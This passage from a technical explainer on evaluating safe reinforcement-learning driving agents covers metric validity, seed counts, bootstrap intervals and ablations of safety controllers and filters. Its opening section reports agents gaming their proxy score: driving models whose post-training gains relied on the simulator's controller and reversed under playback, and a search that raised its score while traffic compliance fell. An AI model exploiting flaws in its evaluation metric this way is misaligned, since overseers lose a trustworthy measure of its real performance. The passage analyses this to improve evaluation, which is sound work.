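Some gains also depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. Zhu and colleagues ran the systems in closed loop in two ways. In one, a controller steered a model of the car along the plan, which smooths out sudden movements. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The changes in score after reinforcement learning were:

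| System | With controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

All four would have passed a validation study that used only the controller. With playback, Qwen-Drive left the road 26 times before reinforcement learning and 111 times after it. A real car can't jump to a planned position, so playback is not necessarily the more realistic test, but the reversal shows that the gain was not a general improvement in planning.

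Training on a score does not always corrupt it. NoRD's score improved under both conditions, and in NAVSIM NoRD also drove in the right direction more often and planned smoother paths. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more room for real improvement.

### Metrics that researchers only report

Average speed and completion can have this problem even if no agent trains on them directly. People use them to choose between agents, and choosing the highest score is a weak form of optimisation.

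Zhu and colleagues found that selecting for a high proxy score can be enough to make the score diverge from the behaviour it stands for. TOAD, one of the systems they tested, searches for the path with the highest predicted score without changing the driving model. As the search continued, the top candidate's score rose while its compliance with the direction of traffic fell. The changes were much smaller in the deployed version of TOAD, which also penalises discomfort and straying from the original plan.

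The risk depends on how many candidates there are and whether any of them exploit a flaw in the metric. Suppose 2 percent of a team's agents get the highest scores this way. If the team tests two agents and keeps the better one, it has a 4 percent chance of choosing an exploiter, and if it tests 60, the chance rises to 70 percent. Selection is much less harmful when no candidate exploits a flaw. Luck will somewhat inflate the winner's score, but the winner will still tend to be better than average as long as the proxy and the target are positively correlated. Training is more dangerous than selection because it can create new exploiters.

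Tuning falls between the two. Chen and colleagues tested several safety margins at Thruxton with a car that drove at random, and used the completion results to set a margin of 4.2 metres for one of the agents they trained. They then reported that agent's completion on the same circuit. The effect was probably small, since they adjusted only one number. It would have favoured this agent over the one they were proposing, whose margin they had not tuned in this way.

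Leaderboards allow far more selection. Teams in the 2022 challenge could submit 20 entries a month, but the results don't show a simple pattern between the number of entries at Thruxton and success at Las Vegas. TCS_Autoscape made 60 entries at Thruxton and its success rate fell to 10 percent at Las Vegas, which looks like overfitting to one track. However, xLab_UPenn made only two entries and fell to zero, while UniTeam made 27 and kept its perfect success rate.

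Organisers can reduce the risk by basing the final ranking on a track that has given teams no earlier feedback. Las Vegas only partly met this condition. Teams could not train on it freely, but the eight single-camera teams made 252 entries there, and they could use each result to decide what to change or which version to keep.

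## How many runs and episodes the numbers need

Even if nobody has trained on a metric or selected agents by it, its value is only an estimate from a limited number of runs. Training is partly random, so the same method produces a different agent each time. Testing is random too, so the same agent may finish one episode and crash in the next.

### Training runs and test episodes

Suppose a training method is equally likely to produce a car that always brakes for the last corner or one that never does. A researcher trains one car and tests it for 50 laps. Either every lap will be clean or every lap will end in a crash, so the measured failure rate will be 0 or 100 percent, although the method's true rate is 50 percent. The 50 laps are good evidence about that car, but they are only a single test of the method. Training ten cars and testing each for five laps would also take 50 laps, and would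 almost certainly reveal both kinds of car.

Real agents differ less sharply. Tetteh and Fleming tested ten baseline agents for 50 episodes each on MetaDrive's Hard setting and found catastrophe rates between 14 and 60 percent. The standard deviation of these rates was 13 percentage points, about twice what chance would produce if all ten agents were equally safe.

For *S* seeds and *E* episodes per seed, the standard error of the average, its typical distance from the method's true rate, is

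$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{w}{S\,E}}$$

Here τ is the true standard deviation between agents, and *w* is the average variance between one agent's episodes. The ten baseline agents' results imply a τ of about 0.11 and a *w* of about 0.21. A researcher who can afford 500 test episodes could divide them in several ways:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11.4 points |
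| 5 | 100 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 50 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 2.6 points |

Extra episodes shrink only the second term, so even unlimited testing of one agent would leave an error of about 11 points. Treating all 500 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points, half the correct figure for ten seeds. But adding seeds requires training more agents. Each baseline agent took nearly five hours to train on one graphics processor, so 50 seeds would take about ten days of processor time.

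### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails on a proportion *p* of laps, and the laps are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* laps without a failure. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

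| Clean laps | Rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At the pace of the human experts at Thruxton, 3,000 laps would take about 65 hours.

The model-based controller that Herman and colleagues tested finished all three of its three-lap episodes at Thruxton, which rules out only failure rates above 63 percent per episode, or 28 percent per lap. The human experts' 100 percent completion rate can't be used to set such a limit, because the researchers kept only each player's best three laps. The learning agent failed three times, apparently always at the same place, so its failures may provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

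A leaderboard entry with zero infractions can be equally weak evidence. Twelve single-camera entries in the 2022 challenge had clean records at Thruxton. If each record came from one lap, it rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. Even if every entry crashed on 30 percent of its laps, about 70 percent of the entries would have a clean record after one lap. The Las Vegas counts may be averages over three laps, in which case a clean record there would lower the limit to 63 percent. Counting each of a lap's ten segments as a separate trial gives a limit of 26 percent per segment, but this is no stronger as evidence, because a car with that rate would still fail on 95 percent of its laps.

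The same calculation applies to training runs. In the tail-cost study by Tetteh and Fleming, OQ-SAC stayed within the tail budget on all three seeds in each of three running tasks, but up to 63 percent of training runs on any one task could still produce an unsafe agent. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and gives an upper limit of 7.1 percent when none of them reaches a certain stage of the task. This is higher than the 5.8 percent in the table because the paper uses a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

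### An accidental replication

On the Hard setting, Tetteh and Fleming's agent with the image-based bonus had a catastrophe rate 12.2 points below the baseline's. They estimated the uncertainty with a seed-level bootstrap, which treats each training run as one result:

1. Draw ten of the baseline's ten catastrophe rates at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
2. Do the same for the new agent and subtract the baseline average.
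3. Repeat this 10,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the differences.

The remaining differences ranged from −21.8 to −3.2 points. Treating the episodes as independent would have given about −17.5 to −7, which is too narrow because it ignores the variation between training runs.

Tetteh and Fleming also had a second set of runs, intended to test a calibrated version of the bonus. The calibration was never active in MetaDrive, so the two sets had the same configuration and any difference between them was due to chance:

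| Setting | First set (runs) | Second set (runs) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) | −7.5 points |
| Medium | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) | −6.8 points |
| Hard | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) | +8.2 points |

Simply repeating the training therefore changed the catastrophe rate by more than half the claimed gain. On Hard, the two sets shared four seed numbers, and the average rate for those four was 23.0 percent in the first set and 34.5 percent in the second. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that graphics processors and machine-learning software can add randomness even when the seed is fixed.

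Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they can detect the direction of the improvement on Hard but cannot estimate its size precisely. Combining the two sets makes the direction less certain too. The new agent averages 22.1 percent over all 15 runs, which reduces the gain to 9.5 points. A seed-level interval would run from roughly −20 to +1.

Bootstrap intervals are less trustworthy with very few seeds. On Easy, with three seeds per method, the new agent's catastrophe rate was 18.7 points higher than the baseline's, and the interval of 5.3 to 35.3 points excludes zero. But there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so chance would make all three of one method's results worse than all three of the other's one time in 20. Two of the six runs on Easy tied at 20 percent, which raises the probability to one in ten.

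### Averages and intervals for a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues made bootstrap intervals a standard recommendation in reinforcement learning. In 2021, researchers typically trained each agent three to ten times and often published averages without any measure of uncertainty. To see how much this mattered, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs. The published scores had probably put two of the algorithms in the wrong order. Researchers commonly compared algorithms by their median score across games, which took about 100 runs to reliably detect a 10 percent improvement.

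They recommended a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. For *n* results sorted from lowest to highest, the version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is

$$\text{IQM}=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(j)},\qquad k=\lfloor n/4\rfloor$$

With nine seeds, *k* is 2, so the interquartile mean drops the two best and two worst results and averages the other five. With three seeds, *k* is 0, so it is the same as the ordinary mean.

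Dropping extreme results makes the average more stable, but it is questionable for measuring safety. The interquartile mean of the ten baseline catastrophe rates on Hard is 29.3 percent, close to the ordinary mean of 31.6 percent. The interquartile mean would not change if the worst agent's rate rose from 60 to 100 percent. Evaluators need the discarded results to estimate how often training produces a dangerous agent.

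A confidence interval does not show how much the agents differ either, because it describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as runs accumulate. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. In one task, about 30 percent of the runs failed with scores near zero, which fell outside even the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With ten seeds, those percentiles are close to the worst and best runs, so printing all ten results is simpler.

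Readers also need to know what a "±" means. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation, which measures how much runs differ, from the 95 percent confidence interval, which gives the uncertainty about their mean. For the ten baseline agents on Hard, a table could correctly show 31.6 ± 12.9 (standard deviation), ± 4.1 (standard error) or ± 9.2 (95 percent interval). Herman and colleagues' results tables do not define the symbol.

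The microrobot paper calculates the interval as 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. That multiplier is too small when there are only a few runs, because the estimate of the standard deviation is itself uncertain. If results are roughly normally distributed, the correct multiplier is 4.3 for three seeds, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. The half-width of the interval is then about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. *CRAX* reports a similar pattern in its benchmark, where intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and it uses ten seeds.

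Recent papers have adopted the recommended statistics more consistently than the larger samples that would make them reliable. *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds and describes the interquartile mean with stratified bootstrap intervals as the "community accepted way" to report results. Girstl and colleagues used the interquartile mean with ten seeds. Most results in Tetteh and Fleming's tail-cost study are based on three seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

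The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, when results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each method needs about

$$n\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had their main training, works through a case with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Catastrophe rates on MetaDrive Hard vary more, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A true gain of 12.2 points would need about 14 seeds per method, and a gain of 5 points about 80.

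### Which metrics are noisiest

Average speed usually varies much less between episodes than completion does. In Herman and colleagues' three episodes at Las Vegas, the model-based controller averaged 40.5 km/h with a spread of 0.1, and 69.5 percent completion with a spread of 10.7 points. Completion varies more because a single failure can determine it, while every metre driven contributes to average speed. If the spread is a standard deviation, a 95 percent interval for mean completion would run from about 43 to 96 percent. Segment success rate varies less than completion from lap to lap, because one failure affects only one segment.

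Tail cost is noisier than mean cost because, in a test of 100 episodes, it is calculated from only ten of them. The estimate also tends to be too low. The policy in the earlier example incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and no cost otherwise, so its true tail cost is 100. If a test of 100 episodes includes only seven costly ones, the estimate is 70. If it includes 13, the estimate is still 100, because only the worst ten count. Over many such tests, the estimate would average about 88.

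Differences between seeds add to this noise. OQ-SAC's tail cost of 204 on PointPush1 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 139. More test episodes would make each agent's measured tail cost more precise, but finding the method's typical tail cost would require more training runs.

Costs can also change quickly during training, so the result depends on when researchers measure them. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments on the simulated race track with barriers, two runs of one version of PPO-Lagrangian had a mean training cost of 20.9 in the final epoch, within the budget of 25, but 41.4 over the last ten epochs. If the researchers had chosen the measurement window after seeing the results, they could have reported the method as either safe or unsafe.

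## Using the metrics to test the parts of a constrained agent

Speed and completion measure the whole agent, so researchers use ablation studies to find out which part produces its results. They remove or replace one part, train the agent again and compare the scores. If nothing else changed, and the difference is larger than random seeds alone would produce, that part caused the difference.

Such a result holds only for the agent in which the part was tested. A safety controller might help a car that steers at random but add nothing to one that already drives well. The result also doesn't show how the part works. A controller that brakes at every opportunity will raise completion by slowing the car down, even if it is bad at judging danger.

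Both problems arise in Chen and colleagues' ablation study of their racing agent, SAGE (Safe Autonomous Racing on Ego-vision). Ego-vision is the view from the car's own camera.

### How SAGE drives and learns

In SAGE, the agent described earlier, a performance policy drives for speed and a safety controller takes over when the safety critic scores a proposed action below 3 metres. Neural networks first compress the camera image and the car's speed into 40 numbers. The performance policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After every step, the agent stores the outcome and updates its policies and critics from a sample of stored outcomes.

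The critic learns by the reachability rule, using its score for the next state and the action that the safety controller would take there. The discount factor γ is 0.85 at the start of training, so if the car is 5 metres from the edge of the road and that score is 2 metres, the critic's target is 0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.45 metres. As γ rises to 1, the target falls to 2 metres. Early in training, the unskilled safety controller picks a worse next action than the best one available, so the target underestimates how safe the car could be.

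The safety controller learns by shifting its actions in the direction that raises the critic's score. An error in the critic can therefore cause the controller to take over at the wrong time and choose the wrong action when it does.

### The variants

Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with agents whose safety critic and controller do not learn. They calculated both in advance from a simple model of a car's motion. The controller brakes as hard as it can and steers towards the centre of the track.

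| Agent | Driver | Safety critic and controller | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Learned | None | None |
| SafeRandom | Random actions | Fixed | 3.0 or 4.2 m |
| SafeSAC | Learned | Fixed | 3.0 or 4.2 m |
| SAGE | Learned | Learned | 3.0 m |

Comparing SAC with SafeSAC tests the effect of adding a safety controller, and comparing SafeSAC with SAGE tests the effect of letting that controller learn. The researchers trained each learning agent with five seeds for 250,000 steps and tested it on one lap of Thruxton every 5,000 steps, so each point on their learning curves averages only five laps.

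### What happened during training

In the earliest tests, SafeSAC completed almost 80 percent of a lap and SAC just over 5 percent, but SafeSAC drove at less than 10 km/h. At that speed a lap takes at least 23 minutes, while the human experts in the original benchmark took about 79 seconds.

SafeSAC's completion then fell as training went on. The driver learned to go faster and to avoid actions that would trigger the safety controller. When the controller did take over, the car was often going too fast for it to handle. Full braking with hard steering, the best response under the simple model, made the car lose grip and spin.

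Completion and speed together show that the fixed controller could protect a slow car but not a fast one, and that the driver had moved beyond the speeds at which the controller worked. Completion alone might lead a reader to conclude that training had made the driver worse at driving, and speed alone would suggest that SafeSAC improved steadily.

A safety system can also keep the driving agent permanently slow. Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained agents to race one-tenth-scale cars under a supervisor that overrode unsafe actions. In simulation, the agents never crashed during training and needed about a tenth as much experience, but they learned conservative speeds. A perfect completion score for such an agent should be reported with its speed because, as Evans notes, the safest behaviour is to go slowly.

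SAGE began with much better completion than SAC, although all its policies and critics were randomly initialized. According to Chen and colleagues, its learned controller also recovered the car from marginal positions more smoothly, without the fixed controller's hard braking or spins.

### What the scores support

The results table gives these averages for the learning agents. The last column compares each agent's completion with SAGE's:

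| Agent | Margin | Completion (%) | Speed (km/h) | Welch's *t* against SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 61.6 ± 38.6 | 48.0 ± 30.9 | 0.91 |
| SafeSAC | 4.2 m | 49.1 ± 41.7 | 33.8 ± 26.2 | 1.45 |
| SafeSAC | 3.0 m | 25.7 ± 11.3 | 49.7 ± 3.3 | 4.70 |
| SAGE | 3.0 m | 79.9 ± 23.2 | 53.3 ± 3.8 | |

Welch's *t* divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, without assuming that the two groups vary equally. If "±" is the standard deviation over five seeds, the value for SAGE and SAC is

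$$t=\frac{79.9-61.6}{\sqrt{\dfrac{23.2^2}{5}+\dfrac{38.6^2}{5}}}\approx 0.91$$

With so few runs, *t* has to exceed about 2.4 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If SAGE and SAC were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in ten. If SAGE and SafeSAC were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in five at 4.2 metres and about four times in a thousand at 3.0 metres. These probabilities are approximate because completion scores cannot exceed 100 and are unlikely to follow a normal distribution.

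The table does not define "±". If it means the standard error, the three values of *t* fall to 0.4, 0.6 and 2.1, and none of the differences is significant.

The evidence is therefore strongest that, with a 3-metre margin, the learned safety critic and controller kept the car on the road much longer than the fixed pair. The two agents drove at similar speeds, so slower driving does not explain the gap. The scores do not establish that SAGE completes more of a lap than SAC with no safety controller. If the true difference is 18 points, detecting it reliably would take about 47 seeds per agent.

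Even the best-supported finding depends on a questionable row of the table. The table lists SAGE's average episode as 59 seconds, but 80 percent of a lap at 53 km/h takes about 205 seconds. If the duration and speed are right, SAGE covered only 23 percent of a lap, about the same as SafeSAC at the same margin. The duration is more likely to be wrong, because Chen and colleagues say SAGE's learning curve is ahead of the other agents'.

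### A controller that helps one driver and not another

SafeRandom makes it possible to see how the fixed controller's effect depends on the driver. The completion scores at a margin of 4.2 metres are:

| Driver | No safety controller | Fixed controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5% | 63.6% | +63.1 points |
| Trained by SAC | 61.6% | 49.1% | −12.6 points |

The drop for the trained driver is well within the variation between seeds, so the controller may have done no harm. But the trained driver shows no sign of the large benefit that the random driver got from the controller. Averaging the two changes would give a gain of 25 points, which describes neither driver.

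The random driver's score is uncertain because the paper's text puts it above 80 percent, which disagrees with the table. Over ten seeds, the spread in the table corresponds to a standard error of about 12 points, so the two figures could come from different batches of runs. The controller greatly improves the random driver's score with either figure. The discrepancy matters more for SafeSAC, because the researchers chose its 4.2-metre margin based on the higher figure.

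### What else differed between the agents

SafeSAC and SAGE differ in more than whether the safety critic and controller learn. A confound is a difference that accompanies the one being tested and could explain the result instead.

The main comparison uses a margin of 4.2 metres for SafeSAC and 3.0 for SAGE. Chen and colleagues also ran SafeSAC at 3.0 metres to address this difference, but the same margin does not suit both agents equally. The fixed critic needs a wide margin to allow for the errors of its simple model, and even the random driver's completion fell to 36.5 percent when the margin shrank to 3.0 metres. A fairer test would tune each agent's margin with the same effort and compare the agents at their best settings.

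Only the fixed critic and controller receive the car's exact position and heading, while SAGE estimates safety from the camera image and the speed. This confound favours SafeSAC, so it can't explain SAGE's higher scores, but it may hide part of the benefit of learning.

The agents also keep different training data. SafeSAC stores only the steps on which its performance policy chose the action, while SAGE stores every step. SafeSAC's performance policy therefore learns nothing directly from the steps when the safety controller was driving, which are those when the car was in the most danger. This could favour SAGE, though Chen and colleagues did not test it.

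SAGE replaces the critic and the controller together, so its advantage could come from taking over at better times, driving better after taking over, or both.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ran ablations that separate several of these possibilities. FAITH uses a safety filter, a component that changes a proposed action as little as it can while keeping the agent safe. A learned critic scores the actions, and a neural network computes the correction. The researchers also let a backup policy, trained only to avoid harm, drive on some training runs, and kept the data for the critic and filter to learn from. On a simulated car task they found:

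| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.2 ± 0.7 | 100% |
| New driver trained with the finished filter | 18.5 ± 1.4 | 100% |
| Driver trained without adapting to the filter | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 98.4% |
| No data from the backup policy | 18.2 ± 1.3 | 97.7% |
| Same driver and critic, correction found by random search | 18.8 ± 0.4 | 96.9% |

The last version keeps the driver and critic and changes only how the system picks the corrected action. A test like this could separate the effect of SAGE's critic from that of its controller. Omitting the backup policy's data had a larger effect on a simpler task, in which a particle must stay between two boundaries. The share of safe episodes fell from 100 percent to 83.9 ± 27.9 percent. With three seeds, those figures are consistent with two perfectly safe runs and one that was safe only about half the time. Stored data can therefore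 have a large effect on safety, so it is a serious alternative explanation for part of SAGE's advantage.

### Fewer violations and lower return in Safety Gym

Chen and colleagues also tested their safety critic and controller on two Safety Gym navigation tasks. They added the pair to PPO and compared the result with plain PPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, running each five times. The SAGE version had far fewer violations than the others, and its violations fell during training, but it earned a lower return.

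This experiment compares whole methods with different aims. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are designed only to stay within a cost budget, while SAGE is designed to avoid every violation, so SAGE would probably earn less reward even if its safety controller were excellent. A more informative test would give CPO and PPO-Lagrangian a cost budget near zero.

An agent can have fewer violations without a lower return. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a SAC driver with a safety filter had no violations on two Safety Gymnasium tasks and matched or exceeded the return of plain SAC and CPO. That filter checked actions by rolling them forward in time. A version that relied on a learned safety value, as SAGE does, had some violations, though far fewer than the baselines. SAGE's lower return may therefore come from errors in its critic or from how its driver adapted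 to interventions.

### Crossing the parts

A crossed design tests every combination of the parts under study. For SAGE, the critic and the controller could each be fixed or learned, and the margin could be 3.0 or 4.2 metres, which makes eight versions. Every version should store the same kinds of data, and the learned critic should receive the car's position in at least one extra comparison.

With 12 seeds for each of the eight versions, the crossed design requires training 96 agents. Half have a learned critic and half a fixed one, so the estimate of the critic's average effect compares 48 agents with 48 others. The same 96 agents provide equally large comparisons for the controller and the margin. Changing one part at a time from a common starting version, with 48 agents in each group, would require 192. The crossed design also lets the researcher test whether the effect of one part depends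 on another, though these estimates are less precise than those of the average effects.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three changes to how a simulated drone learns. They filtered its actions during training, penalised it for proposing actions that the filter had to correct, and started episodes only from states that the filter could keep safe. They trained all eight combinations of these changes with five seeds each. Filtering brought violations during training close to zero, and was most effective when combined with safe starting states. Testing the filter alone would have understated its value, because a filter can't protect a drone that starts in an unrecoverable state. All three changes together gave the highest return and the fewest violations in training.

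### Matching speed or safety

If one agent is safer and another faster, an ablation can't show which has the better safety controller. Researchers can resolve this by comparing the agents at equal speed or equal safety. In their study of tail costs, Tetteh and Fleming compare policies at "held return", where a policy counts as controlling the tail only if it earns about as much as a riskier one.

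Few agents match by luck, so a researcher needs to run each at several settings. Zhang and colleagues did this for the hand-designed filter that they compared with FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot walking near a protected area. Lower values of the filter's setting make it stricter:

| Filter | Unsafe runs out of 4,096 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 804 | 2,428 |
| Hand-designed, setting 0 | 2 | 2,094 |
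| Hand-designed, setting 0.1 | 2 | 2,182 |
| Hand-designed, setting 1 | 12 | 2,362 |
| Hand-designed, setting 5 | 213 | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 2 | 2,365 |

FAITH earned 8 percent more than the best hand-designed version that matched its two unsafe runs. A hand-designed version with nearly the same return as FAITH had 12 unsafe runs. If the researchers had tried only setting 5, which had 213 unsafe runs, FAITH's advantage would have looked much larger. The spreads they report measure variation between episodes, not how much the results would change if they retrained the policies.

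An equivalent experiment for SAGE and SafeSAC would train each agent at a range of margins, perhaps 2 to 5 metres, and plot completion against speed. Capping both cars at the same top speed would be simpler but could hide differences that appear only at racing speeds.

### Switching the safety controller off

An agent that drives well with its safety controller on may have learned to drive safely, or it may depend on constant correction. Testing the same trained agent with the controller off shows which is true.

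Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They crossed two additions to training: a filter that corrected unsafe actions, and a safety reward that penalised the robot for proposing them. They then measured how often the robot reached its goal in 1,000 random layouts:

| Added in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
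|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained with the filter look equally good when tested with it on. When tested with it off, the one trained without a safety reward succeeds less often than a policy trained with no safety measures. The safety reward accounts for almost all of the success without a filter, since adding the training filter to it raised the rate by only 0.8 points, within the margin of error for 1,000 tests. The training filter helped more when training included random disturbances to the robot's motion, raising success from 87.6 to 91.7 percent.

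The table has no results for the other two policies with the filter on, so it is unclear whether training with the filter improved the robot's results with the filter, or whether the filter would have brought any policy close to 99 percent. Yang and colleagues also give only one success rate for each version, without reporting how much it would vary if training were repeated.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) explains why a policy can depend so heavily on its filter. Suppose a filter turns both a hard swerve and a gentle drift towards an obstacle into the same safe turn. Both proposals then earn the same reward, so training does not favour the gentler one. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the policy gets no experience of them. In a simulation with three robots and four obstacles, a SAC policy trained with a filter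 reached every goal after the filter was removed, but collided in 98.3 percent of episodes.

Their remedy was to train the policy to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. All three versions that included this training had no collisions in the same simulation, so that test could not rank them. A harder test with 16 robots did:

| Version with imitation of the filter | Episodes with a collision | Goals reached |
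|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| With a learner that uses only recorded actions | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| With SAC | 13.0% | 99.6% |

The version with the fewest collisions also reached the fewest goals, so even an ablation of safety features needs to measure performance as well as safety.

Switching the filter off can also raise performance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew their simulated drone along a path that ran slightly outside the permitted area, where the maximum return was 250. A policy trained without the filter scored 222 with the filter off but 200 with it on, because the filter stopped it from following the whole path. A policy trained with the filter scored 214 with it on and 31 with it off. A researcher who tested only with the filter off would prefer the policy trained without it, although that policy broke the constraints to get its score.

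The same check works for a filter added to a finished policy. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports tests of a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed safely | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The small fall in task completion is not significant, but the paper does not treat this as proof that the rates are equivalent. Likewise, the completion scores of SAGE and SAC do not differ significantly, but the true difference could still be large. The paper also reports fewer collisions with its own filter than with one that works on the robot's joint torques. It does not attribute that gap to where the filter acts, because the two systems draw different safety envelopes around the robot.

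Chen and colleagues report SAGE's scores only with the safety controller on, so readers can't tell how far its performance policy would get alone, or whether training with the controller made that policy drive more or less safely than plain SAC.

### Counting interventions

Researchers can also measure a driver's dependence on its safety controller directly. Over an episode of *T* steps, the intervention rate is

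$$\text{Intervention rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[Q_S(x_t,u_t)<\epsilon\big]$$

where *Q_S* is the safety critic's score, *xₜ* is the state, *uₜ* is the action that the performance policy proposed and ε is the safety margin. This requires no extra driving, because the agent already makes the comparison at every step. The rate treats a slight correction and a complete reversal alike, so researchers should also report the average size of the change. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure it as the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action, and found that penalising this quantity in training worked best.

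Evaluations should plot the intervention rate over training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected the path of a simulated drifting car. Its corrections were large early in training and became smaller as the driver's proposals became safer. The early episodes still ended prematurely with the car far off its path, so frequent correction did not mean that the car was well protected.

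A low rate is just as ambiguous. The driver may have learned to stay out of danger, or the critic may be failing to flag it, like the critic with a perfect AUROC score whose values never fall below the cut-off. Evaluators can separate these explanations by recording whether the performance policy or the safety controller was driving when each infraction happened. An infraction under the performance policy means the critic failed to flag the danger, while one under the safety controller means that the controller either took over too late or handled the car badly. The fixed controller's spins at Thruxton belong in the second group, but Chen and colleagues' results tables do not count them.

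Unnecessary interventions are harder to detect, because nothing bad happens. A filter that blocks almost everything can still produce long episodes. The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops training its filter when the average length of test episodes no longer improves, so it could settle on such a filter. To counter this, the method trains the filter more often on high-return situations, where excessive caution would do the most harm.

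A driver and a filter can also work against each other without it showing in the return. If the driver keeps proposing forbidden actions and the filter keeps reversing them, the controls jump back and forth, which is called chattering. Two of the drones that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without a filter had nearly equal returns with the filter on, at 200 and 199. On the researchers' measure of how fast the controls changed, the first drone scored 16.4 and the second, which had been penalized in training for breaking constraints, scored 3.2. On real hardware, the first drone would put much more strain on its motors.

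### Separating matched pairs from other comparisons

Readers of a results table with many agents may make comparisons that the experiments were not designed to support. In their vision-language study, Tetteh and Fleming trained 11 methods on the simulated race track with barriers. They base their main conclusions about individual parts on three pairs of methods that have the same seeds and settings and differ in a single part. They do not treat the other differences between rows as ablations, because several methods used different training settings.

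On the race track, 8.0 percent of episodes with Tetteh and Fleming's agent were catastrophes, compared with 2.5 percent for a baseline with matching settings and 18.3 percent for another version of that baseline. The agent looks worse than the first baseline and much better than the second. The second baseline differed in its seeds, its number of updates and the initial strength of its penalty on cost. The matched baseline had only two training runs, and they conclude that the comparison provides no information about safety.

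Matched comparisons remove confounds, but their results are still noisy. In one matched pair, leaving out the confidence weighting raised the average training cost from 30.5 to 40.2. In another, the cost rose only from 40.2 to 40.7 without the term that adjusts the cost penalty according to how dangerous the camera images look. With three seeds per method, neither result could have reached a one-sided *p*-value below 0.05, however large the difference.

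Tetteh and Fleming tested the penalty term without training new agents. They took the logs of 189 training runs that had used the term and recalculated every update of the penalty without it. Removing the term never changed the strength of the penalty by more than 0.0004, while the strength typically ended training at around 1. The term was therefore too weak to have affected the agents' safety.
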